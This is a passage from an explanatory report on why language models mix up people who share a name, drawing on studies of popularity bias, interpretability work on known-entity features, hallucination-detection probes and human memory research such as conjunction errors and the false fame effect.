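This is more useful than the original theorem when applied to the Tarnbrooks. Suppose "the soil chemist" has the maximum effect, making the chemist ten times as likely and the cellist a tenth as likely. If the cellist appears in 90 documents and the chemist in ten, the odds move from 9:1 for the cellist to about 11:1 for the chemist. If the namesake is instead a film star with 9,990 documents, the odds start at 999:1 for the star and fall only to about 10:1. No one has measured B, and it presumably varies with the detail. A unique job title should move the odds further than "musician".

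### Does fame itself attract the wrong answer?

In all eight TrapQA settings, models failed less often when the excluded scientist was the more famous, although the theorem suggests that fame should make a wrong candidate harder to reject. Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame from Wikipedia page views, article length and external links. GPT-5.2 at high effort failed on 8.2% of questions when the excluded scientist was the more famous and on 13.5% when not. For Claude at low effort, the figures were 17.4% and 34.2%. The researchers conclude that the errors come from specific associations, such as a link between a person and an award or university, rather than from a general preference for famous names.

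Another possible reason for the pattern is that the deciding fact is often something the excluded scientist has and the right one lacks, as in the Nobel example. Models know more about famous people, so they are more likely to know such a fact when the excluded scientist is famous. Fame could then pull models towards the wrong answer and still reduce errors overall.

However, one of the paper's secondary results counts against a strong pull toward the more famous scientist. When a model got exactly one probe right, it had given the same reply about both scientists, so its replies could not decide between them. In these cases, GPT-5.2 at high effort chose the more famous scientist 45.9% of the time. Indifference to fame would produce about 47%, given the model's accuracy on these questions and assuming that the right scientist was the less famous one in 61.3% of them, as in the full set. In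 the other settings, the rate ranged from 44.7% to 50.0%. These results give good reason to doubt a general preference for fame in this task. They give less reason to accept the alternative, because the researchers could not measure how often any particular association appears in the training text.

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, reach the opposite conclusion using 12,210 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o generated 20 wrong answers to each question, and the researchers drew different sets of three from these, keeping the question and the right answer the same. All three wrong answers have more Wikipedia page views than the right one in the "popular trap", and fewer in the reverse control. They tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

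Their most striking figures result largely from the experiment's design. When a model got a question wrong in the trap after answering it correctly without options, it chose an option more popular than the correct answer 99.8% of the time. But every wrong option in the trap is more popular than the correct answer, so a figure near 100% was almost guaranteed. The design also explains the strong negative correlation between correctness and the popularity of the chosen option (−0.89 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite).

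Accuracy is a fairer measure, and it barely changed among the open models. On one of the four question sets, Llama-3-8B scored 44.9% with randomly chosen wrong answers, 45.5% in the trap and 44.9% in the reverse control. Gemma-2-9B improved in the trap, from 29.3% to 33.6%. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that world-famous but irrelevant names are easier to rule out than obscure names that fit the question. Accuracy did fall somewhat for stronger models, from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

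The choice among wrong options also suggests a preference for popular ones. DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose a wrong option in 68.9% of the trap questions. It chose one of the two most popular wrong options in 66.0% of the questions, compared with the 45.9% expected if its wrong answers had been spread evenly over all three. GPT-4o rated popular options as more plausible, but the correlation was weak (below 0.24). Popularity therefore seems to influence which wrong option a model chooses more than whether it chooses one.

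In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of popularity. They asked models which of two rivers is longer or which of two cities has more people, and separately asked for each river's length or each city's population. The models' choices often contradicted their own numbers, and choosing by those numbers would have been more accurate.

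Popular things are often larger, so the researchers selected comparisons in which popularity favoured the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the other cues. Models were 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to answer correctly when popularity favoured the right answer as when it favoured the wrong one. This would raise an accuracy of 50%, for example, to between 55% and 62.5%. The order in which the question named the two things mattered more. For the smallest Qwen3 model, a favourable order nearly doubled the chance of a right answer. In the largest models, having the right numbers made a right answer about 1.5 times as likely. Popularity does sometimes override numbers the model has right, but its effect is modest.

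Lehmann and colleagues also tested association, using word vectors to measure how close each name is to words such as "longest". Association had the weakest effect, a factor of about 1.05 to 1.15. This doesn't fit well with Hu and colleagues' preferred explanation, although closeness to "longest" is a much cruder measure than a link between a scientist and a prize. The larger models in the study also relied more on their own numbers when these were accurate, which is hard to reconcile with a law in which errors simply grow with model size.

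Much of the disagreement comes from how useful fame is in each task. In the river comparisons, fame is a usable clue because well-known rivers tend to be long. In TrapQA, fame doesn't indicate whether someone fits the description, but a model has more information about famous people, which helps it exclude the wrong person. In the multiple-choice trap, fame offers neither advantage and mainly affects which wrong option looks familiar.

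### What changes when the two people share a name

None of these tests gives two people the same name. Einstein and Witten each have their own cue in the prompt, so a model can retrieve what it knows about either. "Odile Tarnbrook" is a single cue for two women, and it leads mostly to the cellist. With a shared name, being more famous is nearly the same as being more strongly associated with the name. A model might therefore show no preference for the more famous person when choosing between Einstein and Witten and still default to the cellist.

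The entity linker REL made this kind of error when it chose its default entity for a name despite clues in the text. The overshadowing experiments come closest to explaining the error because their common and rare facts share most of their wording and differ in one detail, like questions about two namesakes.

Probes like "Did Albert Einstein receive the Nobel Prize?" also stop working when two people share a name. "Did Odile Tarnbrook teach soil chemistry?" has no single answer, because one Odile Tarnbrook did and the other didn't. Adding a birth year or employer would make the probe unambiguous, but it would also give the model identifying details that were deliberately left out of the main question.

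TrapQA also names both candidates, so the prompt shows that there are two to choose from. Someone who asks about an obscure person rarely mentions the namesake, and may not know that there is one. The closest of these tests to that situation is a version of the multiple-choice questions in which the right answer is "None of the above". Abdallah and colleagues found that the models chose that answer 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time.

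A small change to the training sets of Zhang and colleagues would test namesakes directly. Researchers could invent pairs of people, give half of the pairs a shared name and the other half two different names, and vary how much text each person gets, from 1:1 to 100:1. Every question would include the person's occupation. If the shared-name pairs produced more errors at the same ratio, the extra errors would be due to the shared name. Comparing how steeply errors rise with the ratio in each group would show whether fame matters more when people share a name.

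## What happens inside the model when it reads a name

The experiments so far compared prompts with answers. Researchers who have a model's weights can also record its internal state at each token, including the last token of a person's name. Suppose someone asks about the soil chemist and the model describes the cellist. A detector that uses the model's internal state can catch this error only if that state differs from the model's state when it correctly answers a question about the cellist.

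### Features and steering

At each token, a model's state is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B. A single number rarely means anything on its own, but some patterns across the list do. Researchers call these patterns features. A model may have one feature for basketball and another for French text, and a French article about basketball would produce a state that contains both.

To find features, researchers train a separate network called a sparse autoencoder. As *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes, they record the model's states on a large body of text and train the autoencoder to rebuild each state x from a much longer list of candidate features:

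x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b.

Here d₁ is the pattern of the first feature, a₁ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, so nearly all the a's are zero for any one state. The researchers look at the passages in which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "basketball". The label is their interpretation and can be wrong.

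Steering turns a feature up by adding a multiple of its pattern d to the model's state x, giving x_new = x + αd, and letting the model continue from there. A negative α turns the feature down. If this changes the answer more than steering a randomly chosen feature does, the feature influences the answer rather than merely correlating with it.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that separate names a model has facts about from names it doesn't. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, complete sentences about each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and the researchers dropped the rest. They then compared how often each feature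 was active at the last token of known and unknown names.

Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The best of them worked for all four types of entity and appeared in the middle layers. In the smaller model, a known-name feature was active on Michael Jordan and LeBron James, and an unknown-name feature was active on Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Activity in a known-name feature is a known-entity signal, which shows that the model treats a name as one it can recall facts about.

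These features affect whether the model answers. The researchers asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. When they turned up the unknown-name feature, the model refused nearly all of them. When they removed that feature's pattern from the model's weights, it refused far fewer. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss. The added patterns were about twice as large as the state itself. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

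The features also affect how facts reach the answer. Each layer contains attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads carry a person's attributes from the last token of the name to the position where the answer begins. Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Turning up the unknown-name feature reduced that weight even for a known name, and turning up the known-name feature increased it.

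As with PopQA, people who share a name could have distorted the labels. If the model gave the cellist's facts when Wikidata's entry was for the soil chemist, the name would be labeled unknown even though the model associated many facts with it. Such cases would appear as "unknown" names with an active known-name feature. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that their labels contain errors, but they did not check for this kind.

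### A refusal that known names switch off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features that raised or lowered the probability of a particular output token.

One of their prompts concerned Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. The model continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". But when a user in a chat asked which sport he plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. In the graph for the apology, some features pushed towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Chat formatting alone was enough to activate the "can't answer" features, so refusal is the default. Features for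 unfamiliar names, which also seem to become active whenever a name appears, further strengthened the "can't answer" features.

When the user asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". His name activated features specific to him, which activated more general "known entity" and "known answer" features, and these suppressed the "can't answer" features. On this account, the model declines unless something in the prompt is familiar enough to switch the refusal off, so it doesn't need to detect that a name is unknown.

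The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they turned up the "known answer" features, the model gave Batkin a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned those features down in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". But turning up the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question, contrary to what the account would suggest. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, analysing even a short prompt took a few hours of human work. This helps explain why the evidence consists of a handful of examples.

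These refusal features can also activate when the model knows the answer. In an August 2025 example on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, an "I don't know" feature became more active when the model played a preschool child, although the model could answer the question when it was not playing a role.

The most relevant example for namesakes is a mistake the model made without steering. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Karpathy didn't write it. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, the model answered that it could not confidently name one.

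Several of the known-entity features from the Jordan prompt were active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and none were active for Batson. When the researchers weakened these features enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy too. His name seems to have been familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although the model could not recall any of his papers.

Anthropic's summary describes such misfires as cases in which a name is familiar to the model but the model has no other information about the person. That doesn't quite fit Karpathy, because the model evidently associated him with deep learning, and the wrong paper came from his field. A known-entity signal responds to the name as a whole, so it can be active even when the model lacks the particular fact a user asks for.

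### How a shared name could cause the same failure

Neither group tested two people with the same name, so applying these findings to namesakes is an inference. Suppose a user asks, "Where did Odile Tarnbrook, the soil chemist, study?"

1. The early layers combine the pieces of the name at its last token. The model processes text from left to right, so the words "the soil chemist" cannot affect the state at this token. The state is the same as it would be in a question about the cellist that began with the same words.
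2. The training text contains much more about the cellist, so the name activates features tied to her, and these activate the known-entity features.
3. The known-entity features suppress the default refusal and increase the attention that later tokens give to the name.
4. The model processes "the soil chemist". If it has stored facts about her and these words bring them up, the answer can still be right. If it has stored none, it should decline, but the refusal is already weaker.
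5. The attention heads carry over whatever the name is most strongly linked to. If that is the cellist's conservatoire, the result is a substitution. If the model instead picks a plausible university for a chemist, it is a fabrication like the Karpathy answer.

On this account, a known-entity signal has the same weakness as counting a name in the training text, because both reflect how much text there is about everyone with that name. The refusal would stay in place for an obscure person with a unique name, as it did for Batkin and Batson, but not for one with a famous namesake.

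A name that nearly matches a famous one may be less likely to cause blending than an exact match. Changing "Michael Jordan" to "Michael Joordan" was enough to make Gemma treat the name as unknown. But "Joordan" is an obvious misspelling, and the result may not apply to ordinary variants such as Jeffery and Jeffrey.

Step 4 is the weakest step, because later tokens may correct the model's initial interpretation of the name. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing it directly in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*. They tested whether a model's states separate the different people, places and organisations that one expression can refer to, such as "Obama" for Barack or Michelle. They took sentences in which the context makes the meaning clear, recorded the state at the last token of the expression, and measured how well the states formed one cluster per entity,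 with a score of 1 meaning complete separation.

The five models in the study scored between 0.8 and 0.9 on ambiguous expressions. In Llama-2-7B, the score rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8 of 32. The hidden states for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at first but clearly separate by layer 8. Models can therefore use context in their early layers to separate entities with the same name.

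However, Sakata and colleagues gave each model every sentence twice, which ordinary users don't do, and recorded the state at the second occurrence, when the model had already processed the words that follow the name. They also left out every entity with fewer than five mentions in their data, which removes many of the obscure ones. They then compressed the states with a method that uses labels showing which entity each mention refers to. They did not apply this step to the random baseline, so some of the separation may come from the method.

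They had to repeat the sentence, which suggests that word order matters. In "Where did the soil chemist Odile Tarnbrook study?", the identifying words come before the name, so they can affect the model's state at the name's last token. If the inference above is right, this wording should produce fewer substitutions than the one that puts the profession after the name.

### Errors that look like correct recall

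If a substitution results from ordinary recall, it may be hard to distinguish from a correct answer by looking inside the model. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on other errors in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, which distinguishes two kinds of wrong answer. An associated hallucination draws on something the model has learned to connect with the person. For example, a model might say Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears with his name. An unassociated hallucination has no such connection, as when a model with no facts about Brenda Johnston says she was born in Portland.

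The researchers asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. To classify a wrong answer, they blocked attention from the tokens of the name and measured how much the probabilities of the possible answers changed. They called the error associated if this change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Of Llama's 12,293 answers, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors.

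Inside the model, associated errors closely resembled correct answers. In both cases, the name produced a state of about the same strength, and similar amounts of information flowed from it to the answer. Unassociated errors had a weaker state and less information flow. At the last token before the answer, the states for unassociated errors formed their own cluster, while those for associated errors overlapped with the states for correct answers. On a standard measure of separation, where 0 means two groups overlap and 1 means they are far apart, unassociated errors scored 0.40 against correct answers and associated errors scored 0.00.

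Cheang and colleagues then tried several detectors on each kind of error. The table gives each detector's AUROC for Llama. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| State at the last token of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
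| State at the last token before the answer | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

With the alarm threshold at 0.5, one detector caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers.

Some of the resemblance follows from the definition. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the name more than an average correct answer does, so these errors were selected for looking like recall in that respect. The researchers acknowledge this for the attention results. Their other measurements, such as altering the state at the name directly, were not used to classify errors and showed the same resemblance, which makes the finding more convincing.

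### Why a substitution should count as an associated error

A model would have learned to connect the cellist's birth year, 1931, with "Odile Tarnbrook". If researchers blocked attention from the name, the model would lose the association that leads it to produce 1931, and the probabilities would change sharply. A substitution should therefore be an associated error, as should the borrowed parts of a blend, while an invented date would be unassociated. Cheang and colleagues didn't test this. They restricted their questions to people because songs often share titles, but they don't report checking for people who share names.

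A substitution may be even harder to detect than the associated errors they studied. Obama was not born in Chicago, so a detector might at least pick up that his name has the wrong kind of link to Chicago. But the cellist was born in 1931, and the model recalls that fact correctly.

When the user gives only a name, no detector can tell from the model's internal states, even in principle, whether the model has answered about the right person. The question "When was Odile Tarnbrook born?" produces the same internal states whichever Odile Tarnbrook the user means. Any detector that reads those states must therefore give the answer "1931" the same score whether it is right or wrong, so its AUROC for telling the two cases apart is exactly 0.5.

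An associated error can occur whether or not the model has stored the right fact. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls a substitution a "semantic illusion" if the model can give the chemist's birth year when asked the same or an equivalent question, and a "confabulation" if it can't, however the question is worded. The cellist's year would come from the same association with the name in both cases.

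In Cheang and colleagues' study, Llama answered 5% of questions about the people with the fewest page views correctly, made associated errors on 1% and made unassociated errors on 94%. A strong substitution about an obscure person would count as an associated error, so most errors about obscure people in this test seem to have been inventions rather than facts about a famous namesake. This is weak evidence, because a moderately known namesake might produce an association below the threshold, and a small model often can't answer the four questions about family and birth even for well-known people. The figures also don't show how often substitution happens to obscure people who do have a famous namesake, since most people in the sample may not have had one.

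Among the most-viewed people, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Fame halved the error rate, from 95% to 48%, but it raised the associated share of errors from about 1% to 29%, and the remaining errors are harder to detect from the model's internal states. Hu and colleagues also found a lower error rate for famous people in TrapQA, where GPT-5.2 at high effort made errors on 5.1% of questions when at least one of the two scientists was among the most famous 1%, compared with 10.9% otherwise.

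### Probes that check an answer as the model writes it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the state at a token, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to estimate, token by token, whether a name, date or citation is wrong. The probe runs while the model writes and needs no search.

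To get labels, the researchers had models write long answers to thousands of factual prompts. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, then marked each specific detail as supported or not. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also trains small additions to the model's layers reached 0.90. Measures of the model's uncertainty reached at most 0.71. The best single "unknown" feature that Ferrando and colleagues found in an older Gemma chat model reached 0.73 on short questions.

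Even at 0.90, the stronger probe makes many mistakes. When Obeso and colleagues set it to wrongly flag 10% of correct details, it caught 72% of the wrong ones. In a biography with 18 correct details and two wrong ones, it would flag on average about 1.4 wrong details and 1.8 correct ones. The researchers also used probes to stop a model before it completed a doubtful answer, but they could not reduce errors meaningfully without losing about half of the correct answers. They consider the probes too unreliable for practical use.

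A detector can also score well overall while nearly failing on associated errors. In Cheang and colleagues' data for Llama, these made up 16% of all errors. If a detector had an AUROC of 0.69 on them and 0.93 on the rest, its overall AUROC would be 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 = 0.89. This case is idealised, because 0.69 and 0.93 come from detectors trained separately on each kind of error, and a detector trained on a mixture reached only about 0.8. But it shows that an overall score near 0.90 is little evidence that a detector catches substitutions.

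The test data in Obeso and colleagues' study contain some true facts attached to the wrong person or event, which the researchers call relational errors. Claude's instructions require a detail to fit its context as well as exist, so a real prize that someone else won should count as an error. One marked passage, for example, has someone "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy is real, so only the claimed link can be false. The researchers note that their method is not designed for such errors and give no separate score for them.

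The labelling could also miss blends, as FActScore does, because Claude's web search could return a namesake's page that seems to support a borrowed fact. To check the labels, the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, including wrong dates and misattributed quotations. Claude found 81% of them, but none was designed to involve a namesake. The data also contain little about obscure people, because the biography prompts were about notable people and the researchers removed answers in which a model explicitly refused.

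### Newer studies and larger models

Later studies have improved the detectors but haven't tested them on namesakes. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network and reports better detection. *HalluSAE* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to look for features that accompany particular kinds of error. It links two features to answers that replace one entity with another, and others to wrong numbers. Features like the first two might respond to substitutions, but the replaced entity could also be a city or a company, and the two entities don't have to share a name.

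Obeso and colleagues' probes worked better on the 70-billion-parameter Llama than on the 8-billion-parameter one, but the steering effects that Ferrando and colleagues found were weaker in larger models. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the known-entity experiments on a leading 2026 model, and outsiders can't run them on commercial models because developers keep the weights private.

The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku may not be typical either. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) compares how a panel of models responds to names, using only their answers. Some models often reply that a person is unknown to them. Others always produce a confident biography, even if it describes the wrong person. A familiar name can hardly be switching off a refusal in these models, since they write a biography whether or not the name is familiar.

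## Comparison with human memory errors

People also sometimes find a name familiar without remembering whose it is, or combine two people into one. Psychologists have studied these mistakes for decades. Comparing them with language models' namesake errors is useful only if the comparison is specific, because "the model misremembered, as people do" could describe almost any wrong answer.

### New items made from old parts

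*Memory-conjunction errors* (Reinitz, Lammers and Cochran, 1992) describes a man who had just met a Mr Gillcrest and a Mr Rosemond and then called one of them "Mr Rosecrest". In a conjunction error like this one, someone remembers an item they never encountered, made up entirely of parts from items they did. Conjunction errors are the human memory errors most like a blended biography. Psychologists use "blend" differently, for a compromise between two memories. Averaging the two Odile Tarnbrooks' birth years and answering 1952 would be a blend in their sense, while giving the cellist's birth year, 1931, to the chemist would be a conjunction error.

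Underwood and Zimmerman (1973), in *The Syllable as a Source of Error in Multisyllable Word Recognition*, had already produced such errors with single words. They showed 120 students two-syllable words one at a time, then asked them to pick the old word from pairs of one old and one new word. The students chose the new word more often when it combined syllables from two words they had studied. Arnould, citing research by Jones and Atchley, gives the example of people who studied "checklist" and "needlepoint" and then falsely recognised "checkpoint". Underwood and Zimmerman proposed that memory keeps track of how often each syllable has occurred, as well as each word. Changes during the test suggested that the test words also added to these counts.

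To measure the error, Reinitz and colleagues added a comparison between recombined and half-new faces. In their face experiments, students studied six drawn faces for 30 seconds each, did an unrelated task, and then judged whether they had seen exactly the same face before. A recombined face had the hair and mouth of one studied face and the eyes and nose of another. A half-new face had one studied set of features and one unstudied set. The table shows how often students answered "yes" in three of the experiments.

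| Test face | 24 students | 30 students | 48 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied | 87% | 82% | 71% |
| Recombined | 46% | 57% | 52% |
| Half new | 23% | 20% | 19% |
| Wholly new | not tested | not tested | 13% |

If students had judged only how familiar a face felt overall, each old part should have added about the same amount to the rate of "yes" answers. Instead, in the last experiment the first old part added six percentage points and the second added 33. Percentages can distort such steps, but the steps are also unequal on the usual scale for recognition tests, at 0.25 and 0.93 standard deviations. That scale assumes that familiarity is normally distributed and that people say "yes" when it exceeds a fixed level.

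Reinitz and colleagues conclude that the errors occur only when every part is old, but the evidence for "only" is thin. They found no significant difference between half-new and wholly new faces, but reliably detecting a six-point difference would take nearly 600 independent judgements of each kind, and this experiment had 96. Familiarity alone could also produce the same ordering if, instead of adding up part by part, it grows faster than the number of old parts.

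Their recall experiment is closer to writing a biography, because participants aren't shown wrong answers that they could accept. The students studied 18 sentences such as "The lawyer saw the bear" and later wrote down as many as they could. On average, they got 8.9 right, wrote 0.79 that joined nouns from two studied sentences, and wrote 0.13 that contained a noun from outside the list. Reinitz and colleagues argue that familiarity can't easily explain errors that people produce themselves. But some of these errors could be guesses. The students also wrote incomplete sentences with only one noun, and someone who remembers just "lawyer" and wants to fill the gap will probably choose another noun from the list. The researchers didn't ask how sure the students were of their sentences.

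In the face experiment with 30 students, those who wrongly accepted a recombined face rated their confidence at 4.19 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.48 for faces they had studied. In a test with nonsense words, a warning made students more cautious but no better at telling studied words from recombined ones. When the researchers told them that some words would combine syllables from two studied words, wrong acceptances of those words fell from 33% to 19%, but correct acceptances of studied words also fell, from 93% to 84%.

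Most of this evidence involves syllables, nouns and line drawings. Devitt (2015) studies the same error in autobiographical memory, where people occasionally combine details from separate events in their lives and accept the result as a real memory. These memories are more like biographies, but they share more than a name because the same person took part in both events.

### Familiar names and false fame

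The false fame effect is a human memory error involving names. *The more "mental miles" traveled during daydreaming task, the greater one's susceptibility* (Buchli, 2026) describes the original 1989 experiment, in which participants read aloud a list of unknown names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. Either immediately or 24 hours later, they had to pick out the famous names from a mix of these names, new unknown names and famous ones. They mistook about 12% of the unknown names they had read earlier for famous ones when tested immediately, and 16% a day later. The usual explanation is that after a day the name still seemed familiar, but people had forgotten reading it in the list.

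A rise of four points is small, and on its own might mean only that people grew more willing to call any name famous. A related study, *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized* (Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley, 1989), provides a better test because it compares names that people had read with new ones. In one experiment, 40 students read 40 unknown names aloud. Half the students also had to listen to a stream of digits and detect runs of three odd numbers. The researchers then told everyone that none of the names they had read was famous, so students who remembered reading a name had a reason to reject it.

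| Attention while reading | Old names called famous | New unknown names called famous | Old names recognised from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 19% | 31% | 63% |
| Divided | 27% | 17% | 30% |

Having read a name made students less likely to wrongly call it famous when they had full attention, but more likely when their attention was divided. Jacoby and colleagues explain this by distinguishing familiarity, the feeling of having met something before, from recollection, which retrieves where and when. Reading a name increases both, but distraction mainly impairs recollection.

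They also estimated how often students called an old name famous when they failed to recognise it. With full attention, students called 19% of the old names famous and recognised 63%. If students never called a recognised name famous, all the errors came from the other 37%, which gives a rate of 0.19/0.37, or 51%. The rate for new names was 31%, so having read a name earlier added 20 percentage points. With divided attention, the rates were 39% for unrecognised old names and 19% for new names, again a difference of 20 points. Distraction therefore seems not to have reduced the gain in familiarity. The calculation assumes that the later recognition test showed equally well in both groups what students had recognised while judging fame.

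This two-process account can also explain conjunction errors. A recombined word feels familiar because its parts do, but recollecting one of the original words gives people a reason to reject it. *Study repetition and the rejection of conjunction lures* tested this by making some people answer quickly and others wait. The hurried groups accepted fewer studied words and more recombined ones, a pattern that is hard to explain by a general readiness to say "yes". This supports the idea that recollection helps people reject recombined words. A competing view is that people make these errors by recollecting parts and joining them wrongly. Both could be true, particularly if recall and recognition go wrong in different ways.

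According to the source-monitoring account, someone who finds "Sebastian Weisdorf" familiar has to decide where that familiarity came from, and if they don't remember the reading list, fame is a plausible explanation. The account predicts that helping people remember the source should reduce the error, and Buchli reports two such results from earlier research. Asking participants to say where they knew a name from greatly reduced false fame. In another study, false fame rose after participants imagined their parents' home, but the increase disappeared when they were prompted to recall what they had thought and felt when they first read the names.

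Buchli varied how far participants' thoughts wandered. In the first of two experiments, 138 students studied unknown names and then spent 90 seconds reading a textbook, drawing their own home or drawing their parents' home. False fame judgements were later most common among those who drew their parents' home and least common among those who read the textbook.

These students only judged whether a name was famous, and none attributed one person's life to another. The researchers had chosen famous names that students would recognise without being able to say what the person had done. False fame therefore resembles a model's decision to answer about an unfamiliar person more than it resembles the biography that follows.

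Mistaken identity itself is harder to study in a laboratory. In a 1985 diary study, Andrew Young, Dennis Hay and Andrew Ellis asked volunteers to record their everyday difficulties in recognising people. Volunteers sometimes mistook one person for another, or found someone familiar without knowing who it was. Diaries include only the mistakes that people notice, and counts of lawsuits over search summaries have the same problem.

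### Many facts attached to one cue

The fan effect, which John Anderson reported in 1974, is the human finding closest to two people sharing a name. Participants learn facts such as "The lawyer is in the park", with some people appearing in one place and others in several. The number of facts attached to a person or place is its fan. As the fan grows, people take longer to recognise each fact. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, give the formula from ACT-R, a theory of memory that developed partly from this finding:

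A = B + Σ W_j (S − ln fan_j).

Here A is how readily a fact comes to mind. B is its starting level, which is higher for facts a person has used often. The sum runs over the cues linked to the fact, W_j is the attention each cue receives, and S is the maximum strength of a link.

Suppose someone knows nine facts about the cellist Odile Tarnbrook and one about the chemist, her birth year. The name then has a fan of ten. If the question also mentions soil chemistry, and that cue leads only to 1974, each cue receives half the attention. The two birth years reach these levels:

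1931: B₁₉₃₁ + ½(S − ln 10)

1974: B₁₉₇₄ + ½(S − ln 10) + ½S.

The shared name weakens both answers equally, so in this theory the fan effect gives the famous woman no advantage. Her only advantage is that her facts start at a higher level. The cellist's year wins if B₁₉₃₁ exceeds B₁₉₇₄ by more than ½S. Sharing a name and being famous are therefore separate causes, and an experiment needs to vary them separately.

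Lewis and Anderson (1976), in *Interference with Real World Knowledge*, extended the effect to real public figures. Participants studied invented facts about well-known people and then verified true ones. The more invented facts they had studied about someone, the longer they took to confirm a true one. They were also slower when the test mixed true and invented facts.

In this interference, a few new facts disturbed long-established ones, which is the reverse of a typical substitution. It also appeared as a delay, whereas a substitution is a wrong answer. Similarly, training a model on a few documents about the chemist might also change its answers about the cellist, and a test that asks only about the chemist would miss that change.

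### Memory tests on language models

Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, lists of facts and then asked it whether particular facts were on them. With 32 person–location pairs, it answered 99.1% of the questions correctly when each person and place occurred once and 91.5% when each occurred twice.

A larger experiment used invented objects and locations and seven fans from 1 to 20. The list contained 980 true pairs, and the test added 980 recombined pairs, each matching an object from one pair with a location from another. GPT-4.1 recognised 97.0% of the true pairs at a fan of 1 and 98.8% at a fan of 20, but the share of recombined pairs it wrongly accepted rose from 16.9% to 52.5%.

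The researchers measured how strongly the model favoured "old" over "new" with

a = log [P(old)/P(new)].

For recombined pairs, the average rose from about −4.7 to 0, or from odds of roughly 110 to 1 against "old" to even odds. For true pairs, it stayed well above zero. ACT-R predicts that a larger fan should weaken the true pairs, so this result fits better with theories in which familiarity is the sum of the matches between a test item and everything on the list. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of links from that of the number of mentions. Each pair occurred once, so an object with 20 locations also appeared 20 times.

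Some human results look similar. Cao and colleagues cite one study in which false acceptances rose from 9% to 22% as the fan increased from 1 to 4, with no consistent fall in correct acceptances. In another, increasing the fan from 1 to 2 raised false acceptances from 3% to 7% but also lowered correct acceptances from 98% to 90%. GPT-4.1 did not show that fall in correct acceptances.

The model also made more errors as the test went on, accepting 12.7% of recombined pairs among the first questions and 64.9% among the last. Each question stayed in the prompt and added another mention of its object and location, which may explain the rise. Underwood and Zimmerman similarly suspected that their test words added to the count for each syllable. But the prompt also became longer, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

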